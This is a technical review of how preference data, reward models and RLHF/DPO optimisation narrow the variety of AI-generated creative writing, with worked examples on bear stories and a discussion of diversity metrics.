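Ordinary preference datasets have too few votes on each item to show how divided readers are. *Artificial Hivemind* collected many more for part of Infinity-Chat, its dataset of open-ended requests. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The paper also collected 25 judgments on each of 10 pairs of answers per request, for 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes spread almost evenly over all the options.

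The researchers then checked how well automatic scores followed the average human rating. They tested 56 language models (scoring each answer by how much probability the model gave it), six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges. All three kinds of score correlated less well with human ratings among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. The comparisons showed the same pattern. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that these models are poorly calibrated when people's tastes differ.

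Part of that drop would appear even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. A bathroom scale that is often wrong by two kilograms will still rank a random group of adults fairly well, but it will do badly with boxers in one weight class. The scale is no worse, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. If a score has correlation r with human ratings, and a subset has only a fraction s of the original spread in those ratings, the standard correction gives a new correlation of

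r × s / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

With r = 0.40 and half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.21 with no change in the model's typical error.

Choosing answers of similar quality narrows the spread of average scores by design. Choosing contested answers also narrows it, because disagreement pulls averages toward the middle of the scale. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, and an average near 5 is possible only if nearly everyone gives a 5. Similarly, a pair that splits readers evenly has an average preference close to zero.

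Chance also matters more in the subsets. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. That error is small when averages range over two points, but large when they all lie within half a point. The smallest high-disagreement subset contains only 15 answers (2% of 750), and a correlation from so few has a standard error of roughly 0.27.

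Narrowed ranges could therefore produce much of the reported drop, possibly all of it. To test this, one could split the 25 raters into two groups and measure how well one group's averages predict the other's within each subset. If agreement between the groups falls as steeply as the models' agreement with the raters, the models aren't the cause. Another test would be to compare contested answers with uncontested ones that have the same narrow range of averages.

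Under either explanation, when readers find two stories about equally good, the difference between the stories' reward scores reveals little about readers. Training will still act on that difference like any other.

### How accurately reward models predict creative preferences

Several benchmarks test whether a model can pick the piece of writing that people preferred, but they determine that preference in different ways. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompts, and treats the story with more upvotes as better. The researchers kept only pairs in which the upvotes differed by at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

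WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, which experts scored from 0 to 3. StoryRMB, a more recent benchmark from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), has 1,133 sets of four stories, and the model being tested has to find the best story in each set. Four AI models first ranked the stories. People then checked the majority's ranking, or made their own where the AI models strongly disagreed.

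| Benchmark | Source of the right answer | Chance | Best existing model | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Expert scores | 50% | 81.8% English, 73.3% Chinese | None tested |
| StoryRMB | AI votes with human checks | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

The StoryRMB figures look low only because there are four stories to choose from. If the other three stories are equally good, finding the best of four 66.3% of the time corresponds to picking the better story in about 86% of pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. *UniCreative* has since reported 80.7% on LitBench with a reward model trained partly on LitBench's training pairs.

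These results are much better than the 52.7% average of standard reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, most likely because of the training data. The LitBench models were trained on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories and then tested on similar pairs. The reward models on WritingPreferenceBench had no such training, and one of the four, AceMath, was built for mathematics. So the 52.7% average suggests that general reward models transfer badly to creative writing, not that a single score can't predict creative preferences at all.

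(The English results for two of those four models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Correcting one of them would probably move the average by only a point or so.)

*Beyond Correctness* instead credits the 81.8% to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. But that figure comes from one model in one language, and the three generative models the paper tested average about 65% across both languages. On LitBench, adding written reasoning lowered a generative reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Reasoning may help some models, but these results don't establish that it explains the difference.

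The paper also reports that scores vary widely between genres, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Most of the percentages for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests it had only about eleven pairs, so differences this large could easily be due to chance.

A reward model that is accurate on old Reddit stories may not give a useful training signal. Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Readers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.33, which is smaller than the familiar story's lead over its rivals. The strongest AI judge did no better than chance.

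Upvotes are also biased. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a judge trained on votes for Reddit stories and warns that agreement with it wouldn't establish quality for human readers. StoryRMB, by contrast, got most of its first rankings from AI models, so an AI judge may score well partly because it has similar preferences. Several existing reward models scored below chance on StoryRMB, and Xia and colleagues found that such models tend to favour AI stories over human ones.

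All three benchmarks test how well a model predicts a collective verdict, and LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench leave out pairs without a clear gap. They therefore provide little evidence about contested stories. In the three-story example, a reward model with perfect Bradley–Terry scores would correctly predict an average of only 57% of individual votes across the three pairs. A model that was also given each reader's group would predict 97%. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) may show a similar ceiling on everyday subjective requests. Seven reward models scored between 60% and 69%, and the paper estimates that people's preferences on such requests split about 70 to 30.

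### Scores that keep the disagreement

A reward model can preserve the disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two such distributional reward models. One predicts the average and spread of a bell curve, and the other gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

The researchers tested both versions on a dataset that mixed votes for the more helpful answer with votes for the more harmless one, without labeling which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by differences between the answers. For the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness votes and 0.77 on the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 on the mixture. A developer can use a drop like that as a sign that the judges are applying different standards.

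They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each predicted range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. On prompts designed to get around safety training, a standard reward model preferred the unsafe answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the several-scores version ranked this way. Caution makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would push the experimental and sentimental stories even further below the familiar one. A developer who wants stories that some readers will love might do better to rank by the top of the range.

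However, votes alone may not reveal the spread. In the bell-curve version, the chance that one story beats another depends on the difference between their averages divided by the square root of the sum of their squared spreads. Suppose all three stories have a spread of 1 and the familiar one's average is 0.36 above the other two. The familiar story is then predicted to beat each of the others 60–40, and the other two to tie. The predictions are the same if the experimental and sentimental stories have a spread of 3 and the familiar one leads by 0.80, so the votes can't show whether those two stories are divisive. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels to the comparisons, which is another reason to collect some ratings.

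If half the readers love a story and half hate it, a bell curve represents it with a middling score and a wide spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows predicted scores to have several peaks, which appeared more often on answers where repeated human ratings disagreed. But two peaks don't show which readers belong to each one.

Separate scores for each group or reader can do that, if the developer records who cast each vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists several methods for handling differing tastes, including personal reward models and MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. In the three-story example, the result of MaxMin-RLHF depends on how much people like their second choice. If fans of the other two stories give the familiar one 6 out of 10, the model should always write the familiar one. If they give it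 3, the model should alternate between the experimental and sentimental stories, because every group then averages 5.

Comparisons don't show which case applies. When each group is fitted separately, one group's scores also can't be compared with another's, because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A developer therefore needs a common scale to tell which group is worst served, and ratings with clearly described levels are the obvious candidate.

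Group scores also need several votes from each reader. An easy first step is to attach an anonymous reader number to every vote and have all readers judge the same few pairs. In the example, a single vote between the experimental and sentimental stories would separate the two large groups, although the indifferent readers would be split between them at random. If readers' answers to the shared pairs help to predict their other votes, the disagreement has a pattern that is lost in a single score.

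## Why optimisation turns a small preference into most of the output

Suppose the reference model writes the familiar, experimental and sentimental bear stories equally often, and their scores are 0.41, 0 and 0, as the 60–40 votes implied. If RLHF reaches its optimum, it weights each story's probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, the familiar story has a weight of 1.5 and the others have a weight of 1, so it makes up 1.5/3.5, or 43%, of the trained model's output. At β = 0.1, with the same votes and scores, its weight is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and its share is 97%.

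### The vote margin and β

The ideal output depends on the score gap divided by β, so dividing β by ten has the same effect as multiplying the gap by ten. The table shows the share of output that goes to a story that outscores two equally common rivals by the same margin.

| Vote against each rival | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 35% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 60–40 | 43% | 97% | over 99.9% |
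| 90–10 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 52–48 vote at β = 0.01 gives a more lopsided output than a 90–10 vote at β = 1. β also varies more than the reward gap does. Published experiments use values of β from 0.001 to 1, a 1,000-fold range, whereas the reward gap for a 90–10 vote is about 27 times the gap for a 52–48 vote.

The votes don't determine which β to use, so developers typically try a few values and keep one that gives a high reward or win rate without garbling the text. Neither the reward nor the win rate falls when the winning stories are all alike.

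The scale of the rewards also matters, because setting β = 1 reproduces the vote only if the rewards are still on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β at 1, the familiar story's share rises from 43% to 97%.

Some training algorithms discard the size of the gap. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group with one bear story of each kind, this gives 1.41 for the familiar story and −0.71 for each of the others, and it would give the same numbers if the gap were 0.004 instead of 0.41. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the result depends only on the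 sign of the difference between the rewards.

According to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), when the reward model scores a group of generated images almost identically, the division magnifies tiny differences, and training optimises for them as if they were meaningful. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* reports that image models trained on human-preference rewards can converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures, and attributes this to over-optimisation of the reward model's biases.

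### What a perfectly trained model would do

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked what the usual objective would produce if training worked perfectly. Following the gradient of that objective moves the model towards the distribution that maximises it. So although researchers often attribute lost variety to a fault in the training process, such as too little exploration, a better algorithm or more computing power brings the model closer to that distribution, however narrow it is.

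For any two answers, the ideal model π* satisfies

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The first term on the right is what the model inherits from the reference model, and the second is what the reward adds.

If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the reward term and grows exponentially with the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

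If the two answers earn equal rewards, the reward term is zero, and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio at every β. Suppose readers like the seal plot and the ice-cream plot equally, but the SFT model writes the seal plot nine times as often. The ideal trained model will then do the same. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse when the ratio is very uneven, which seems too broad, since training hasn't reduced the variety between the two plots. Still, RLHF won't make a narrow SFT model more varied unless the reward favours the rarer plots.

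When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer the trained model gives more often. Suppose readers prefer the ice-cream plot 60–40, but the reference model writes the seal plot nine times as often. The two plots become equally common when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting ratio, which is 0.41/ln 9, or about 0.18. At β = 0.3, the ice-cream plot makes up 30% of the output. At β = 0.1, it makes up 87%. A small β can therefore make a rare story common if readers like it, but both plots remain common only within a narrow range of β. With dozens of plots, no single β is likely to balance them all.

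### Reversing the KL penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Textbooks call it "mode seeking" because a simple curve fitted with it to a two-peaked distribution tends to cover only one peak. A curve fitted with the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), tends to cover both. This suggests that using the forward KL as the penalty instead could be an easy remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons for doubting it. The textbook contrast depends on the curve being too simple to have two peaks, and a language model is flexible enough to represent many. Turning the penalty round also changes the distribution that training aims for, which becomes

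π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep the reference model's ratio here too.

For the three bear stories, this formula gives the familiar one 43% of the output at β = 1, 85% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. The forward penalty concentrates the output on the familiar story less than the reverse penalty does, which gives it 97% at β = 0.1, but that story still makes up nearly all of the output when β is small enough.

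Some researchers think the direction of the KL divergence matters more than this. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the mode-seeking reverse KL for the loss of variety in reasoning models. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy. These arguments concern tasks with checkable answers, and they can be reconciled with the analysis above, which assumes that the model reaches its target. When training stops early or the model can't match the target exactly, the direction could affect which parts of the target the model covers.

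### Rewarding good answers for being rare

If the target is too narrow, a developer can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by altering the rewards, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers that pass it, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Every passing answer y then receives the reward

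r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

and answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

Suppose the reference model writes the seal, lost-bear and ice-cream plots 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and all three pass. With the seal plot as the anchor and β = 0.1, the lost-bear plot gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.05, and the ice-cream plot gets about 0.09. These bonuses exactly cancel the differences in the reference model's probabilities, so each plot makes up a third of the output.

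The method treats all passing answers alike, so a superb story has no advantage over one that barely passes. This suits a developer who trusts the reward model to recognise bad stories but not to rank good ones. Setting the threshold is harder in fiction than in mathematics. GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch for their open-ended task.

MARA also works on exact texts, but the example above treats each plot as a single text. A plot that can be worded in a million acceptable ways would get far more of the output than one that can be worded in a thousand. Longer stories also have much lower probabilities, so they would receive larger bonuses whether or not their plots were unusual.

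In the first test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model already favoured before training. Many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often, without losing correctness.

The second test used a reward model to train a small chat model on 10,000 user prompts. The trained model then gave ten answers to each prompt in a separate test of variety. RLOO, in the table below, is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and MARA was added to an algorithm of that type.

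| Training | Reward from a separate reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting chat model | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 |

The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the forward version's lead over RLOO is about twice its margin of error, and the reverse version's lead could easily be due to chance. A measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under all four kinds of training, and MARA did not reduce the drop. The method therefore looks promising for quality, but its gain in variety is modest at best.

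Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers either, which doesn't fit the paper's title. One likely reason is that the chat model had already been through post-training and so had less variety to lose.

### Matching the votes instead of maximising the reward

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues start with two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. The first has a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises average reward with no penalty gives that answer every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for training that almost entirely erases a minority's preference.

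A KL penalty prevents this extreme result but makes the output depend on how often the reference model writes each plot. If 60% of readers prefer the ice-cream plot, but the reference model writes the seal plot 99 times as often, the ice-cream plot makes up only 1.5% of the output at β = 1, even with a perfect reward model.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by generating pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model very often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length is the cause, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one.

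If so, the result is weaker evidence of collapse than it appears. Even if the model writes long and short stories equally often, a particular 300-token story can be many orders of magnitude less probable than a particular 200-token one, because there are so many more possible long stories. Comparing the probabilities of exact texts therefore can't show whether the model rarely writes a certain kind of story.

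Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for being unpredictable. The model maximises the average of

r(x,y) − log π(y|x)

The average of −log π(y|x) is the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r) and doesn't depend on the reference model. Xiao and colleagues proved that no other regulariser produces these probabilities, apart from variants with extra terms that don't affect the solution.

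For the bear stories, the shares would be 43% familiar and 29% for each of the others, whatever mix of stories the SFT model wrote. These shares match the odds in the head-to-head votes, but readers' first choices were 20% familiar and 40% for each of the others.

The pure form of the method failed on OPT-1.3B. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. One sample output from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. The objective gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of those strings are nonsense.

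Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy reward only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. On pairs of answers, the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Better matching did not clearly increase variety. In the Llama-2-7B run with a mismatch of 1.57, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF. These figures appear to be averages per token, and the run's answers were more than twice as long, so variety across whole answers could have been higher or lower.

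### How common outputs become more common

So far the argument has concerned where training ends up. The route can narrow the output as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simplified model that chooses among a few outcomes and maximises average reward with no penalty. The ratio between two outcomes, i and j, changes over time according to

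d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. Because p multiplies a, the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the larger boost. That makes it more common still, and its next boost is larger again.

A hypothetical model writes one good plot 30% of the time, an equally well-liked one 20% of the time, and broken stories the other 50%. If training follows the equation until broken stories fall to 1%, the first plot rises to 82% and the second falls to 17%. The ratio between the two good plots is then nearly 5 to 1, whereas the ideal KL-penalised solution would have kept it at the original 3 to 2.

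(If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the equation would predict no change. The feedback needs some worse outputs, or random variation in sampling, to start it.)

This may explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the ideal solution would have kept the starting model's ratio between them. Instead, nearly every ordinary run ended with one answer. Those runs narrowed more than the objective required, unless the starting model almost never wrote the other number.

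An entropy bonus may not help if it rewards the wrong kind of variety. In one experiment, a model moved across a grid towards two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the model reached both early on, but by the end almost all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. A familiar plot that can be worded in many ways might have the same advantage over an unusual one.

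The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group. It was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have known sets of valid answers. The correction raised the share of those answers that the model found from 16% to 44% on causal problems, and from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes.

This method is hard to apply to fiction for two reasons. First, somebody has to decide when two stories count as the same outcome. Second, the method aims for output in proportion to reward, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. With scores of 0.41, 0 and 0, the familiar story would make up all of the output, but with the equivalent scores of 10.41, 10 and 10, it would make up only 34%.

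### How DPO departs from the ideal

DPO aims for the same solution as RLHF, but its loss depends only on the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer. Suppose both start at 10% probability, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now 10 times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the comparison. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed both probabilities falling in a small model, Pythia-410M, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists many other reports of this.

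*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of a rejected answer concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was improbable to begin with, which is a reason for caution with pairs whose losing story the model would hardly ever write.

Gaps in the preference data can leave DPO's result undetermined. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three answers, one of which has no preference data. RLHF has a single solution, which gives that answer zero probability, but DPO's loss is just as low for policies that give it a high probability.

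Having too few votes per pair causes a different problem. If one reader compares two stories once, the data contain a 100–0 result, and DPO can always reduce its loss on that pair by making the preferred story more probable relative to the other. No value of β limits this, although stopping training early does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an assumption behind the usual derivation fails, the RLHF optimum doesn't minimise DPO's loss, because a model that separates the pair more widely has a lower loss.

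The number of times each pair was compared can also affect the outcome. DPO's original derivation assumes the model can represent any distribution, which no real model can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that without this assumption, DPO's result depends on which pairs were compared most often, and the average reward can fall below its starting value. A developer who collects a thousand votes on one pair of plots and ten on another may get a different model from one who divides the votes evenly, even if the percentage preferring each plot is the same.

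The size of the effect on the variety of finished stories is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the exact impact of the falling probabilities is not well known, but suggests they may be one reason methods that keep sampling fresh answers during training can do better than DPO.

### Possible is not the same as common

A good argument against the claim that the objective causes collapse is that the ideal solution keeps every output the reference model could write possible. As long as β is above zero, that solution multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of outputs and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

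The proof is sound, but it allows probabilities too small to matter. The experimental bear story makes up 29% of the ideal output at β = 1, 1.7% at β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.01. Even at β = 0.1, someone who requests sixteen stories has a 58% chance of getting the familiar one every time. How concentrated the output becomes therefore depends largely on β.

A larger β can still remove most bad stories without letting small differences in taste dominate the output. Suppose a third of the SFT model's stories are broken and would lose to a sound one 90–10. At β = 1, which is a fairly strong penalty, the broken share falls to about 5%, while two sound stories that split readers 60–40 both remain common. This works only if the reward model's scores are still on the scale of the votes, so a developer should check that scale before choosing β.

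Actual training runs may also stop well short of the formula's optimum. In Xiao and colleagues' standard RLHF runs, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 lowered Llama-2-7B's entropy only from 1.05 to 0.92, and OPT-1.3B's hardly changed. Entropy per token is a poor measure of plot variety, but these changes are much smaller than the formula would suggest for whole answers.

### What to watch during training

A rising reward shows that the model's outputs are scoring higher on the reward model, which may be wrong. A second reward model not used in training gives a partial check, and a small batch of human comparisons gives a better one. If the training reward keeps climbing after these checks stop showing improvement, further training is probably reducing variety without improving quality.

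KL divergence is useful for spotting drift into strange text, but it can stay small while every story acquires the same plot. Turning three equally common plots into one requires a divergence of only ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, for the whole story. For a 300-token story, that is less than 0.004 nats per token. Going from a thousand equally common plots to one requires only about 0.023 nats per token.

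Recording entropy separately for the first sentence and the rest of the story is useful because early choices often settle the setting and characters. A sharp fall near the start of the story is a warning sign that the model's stories are becoming too similar. Steady entropy doesn't rule this out, because a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story.

Somebody should read the output. Before training, the developer can generate sixteen stories for each of about twenty creative prompts, then repeat this at every saved checkpoint with the same sampling settings. Counting the most common opening sentence, character name and basic plot takes little time. Sixteen stories are enough to reveal a plot that is taking over, but too few to show that a rare one has disappeared, because a plot that the model uses 10% of the time has a 19% chance of not appearing in any of them.

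With DPO, the developer should also plot the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, because the margin between them can look fine while both are falling. When both fall, the developer should read what the model now writes instead.

Stopping early can limit the damage, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it leaves the training target unchanged. If one opening starts to replace the others, the developer can return to the last checkpoint that still produced varied openings and continue training with a larger β or a different objective.

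## Measuring whether outputs have become less varied

Reading sixteen bear stories at each checkpoint will reveal a plot that is becoming dominant. But to measure how much less varied the finished model's stories are than its predecessor's, a developer needs more samples, identical settings for both models and a definition of what makes two stories different. The definition matters because the same set of stories can look more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

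### Drawing the samples

A developer should choose the prompts before seeing any results. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance and asked 15 models for metaphors about them, then had a language model label the main idea of each answer in a sample. The most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature. Someone who tested a single topic could have reported severe repetition or very little, depending on the topic they chose.

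Prompts can also force outputs to be similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed instructions such as "in Hemingway's style" from their prompts because any two writers who follow that instruction will sound alike.

The next choice is the number of answers per prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* used 50 from each model, and *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 32. Both models in a comparison need the same number, since a small sample misses rare plots and makes a model look less varied than it is. Adding prompts usually helps more than adding answers, because more stories about a bear don't show how the model handles a ghost story.

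Decoding settings control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Top-p keeps the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p. Suppose a model gives three opening words probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the first word's probability to 91%. Keeping the temperature at 1 and setting top-p to 0.9 removes one of the 10% words, and the other two words get 89% and 11%.

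A change in sampling settings can look like an effect of training. To compare what two models have learned, a developer can use a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit, but to find out what users will receive, they should use the product's own settings. *Artificial Hivemind* used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so its figures include some narrowing from the sampler.

Unfinished or garbled stories differ from everything else and inflate the variety, so Qiu and colleagues removed incomplete and irrelevant answers before measuring it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 132 of the 750 answers about time listed several metaphors to choose from, and all 132 came from five of the 15 models. The developer has to decide whether such a list counts as one answer or several, and that decision can change the result more than training does.

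### Four measures of variety

Word-level diversity takes the least computation to measure. A common version, distinct-n, counts the different runs of n words in a set of outputs and divides by the total number of runs. "The bear met a seal" and "the bear met a crab" contain eight two-word runs, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.63. Longer outputs score lower because they repeat more common phrases, so a fair comparison needs a correction for length. A model can also score well by telling the same story in different words.

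Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of stories (120 pairs for sixteen stories) measures the variety of the set.

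The Vendi score turns those similarities into an effective number of outputs. For n stories, the developer fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to one. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n stories are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If no two stories have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Two stories with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so together they count as 1.4 stories.

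The fourth measure, entropy over labelled ideas, requires someone to read the stories and name each one's plot. The formula is the same, with the plots' shares in place of the eigenvalues. Suppose the bear befriends a seal in 80% of stories, gets lost in 10% and opens an ice-cream stall in 10%. The entropy is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64

and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The three plots are therefore about as varied as two equally common ones.

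Two equally common plots would score 2.0, which is nearly the same, but a user would notice the difference. With the first model, four requests in five produce the seal. The share of the most common plot should always appear beside the effective number. (Some researchers instead divide 1 by the chance that two random stories share a plot, which gives 1.5 for the same shares, so effective numbers are comparable only when they come from the same formula.)

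Labels depend on how finely the reader divides the stories. A story about a bear who befriends a crab could count as a new plot or as another version of the seal plot. There is no standard rule for this, but the same reader can apply one rule to both models' stories without knowing which model wrote them.

### What counts as similar

*Artificial Hivemind* found striking similarity among models' answers to creative requests. For each model and each of 100 requests, the researchers averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs of the model's 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

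To show that 0.8 is high, the researchers compared it with the similarity between randomly paired answers, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to this baseline because most of those pairs answered different requests, such as one about an imaginary religion and one about oxygen in the air.

They obtained answers from 43 of the original models and built a stricter comparison, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. To identify different ideas, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the answers to 15 requests, and they used clustering algorithms to group the embeddings of answers to 50. With the language model's labels, the different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. With clustering, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. So two answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as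 a thief, can still pass the threshold for being alike.

This also affects how to read a Vendi score. Suppose a model writes fifty stories with fifty different ideas. The Vendi score is 5.8 if every pair of stories has a similarity of 0.7, and 3.5 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8. An effective number calculated from embeddings can show that one model's outputs are more varied than another's, but it isn't a count of ideas.

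The stricter comparison removed only part of the effect. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among the different-idea pairs, but I would not attribute all of the remaining gap to excess repetition.

The 61% is for pairs from a single model, while most of the different-idea pairs presumably came from two different models, so one model's habits of style could explain part of the 61%. People also repeat one another's ideas, so a group of human writers would probably exceed a baseline that excludes every repeated idea.

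The 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to the one model expected if all models were perfectly distinct than to 22, but this comparison is only a rough guide because the most similar answers aren't a random draw.

### One river and many rare metaphors

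The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. Based on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the first version of the paper said that answers from 25 models formed just two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. In Schaeffer and colleagues' new set of answers, a plot of that kind captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

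They then labelled what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. In their own 750 answers, 80.5% included a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original researchers' answers, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. "Two clusters" was therefore wrong, but the models still don't look inventive, because they overwhelmingly chose one metaphor and used many others rarely.

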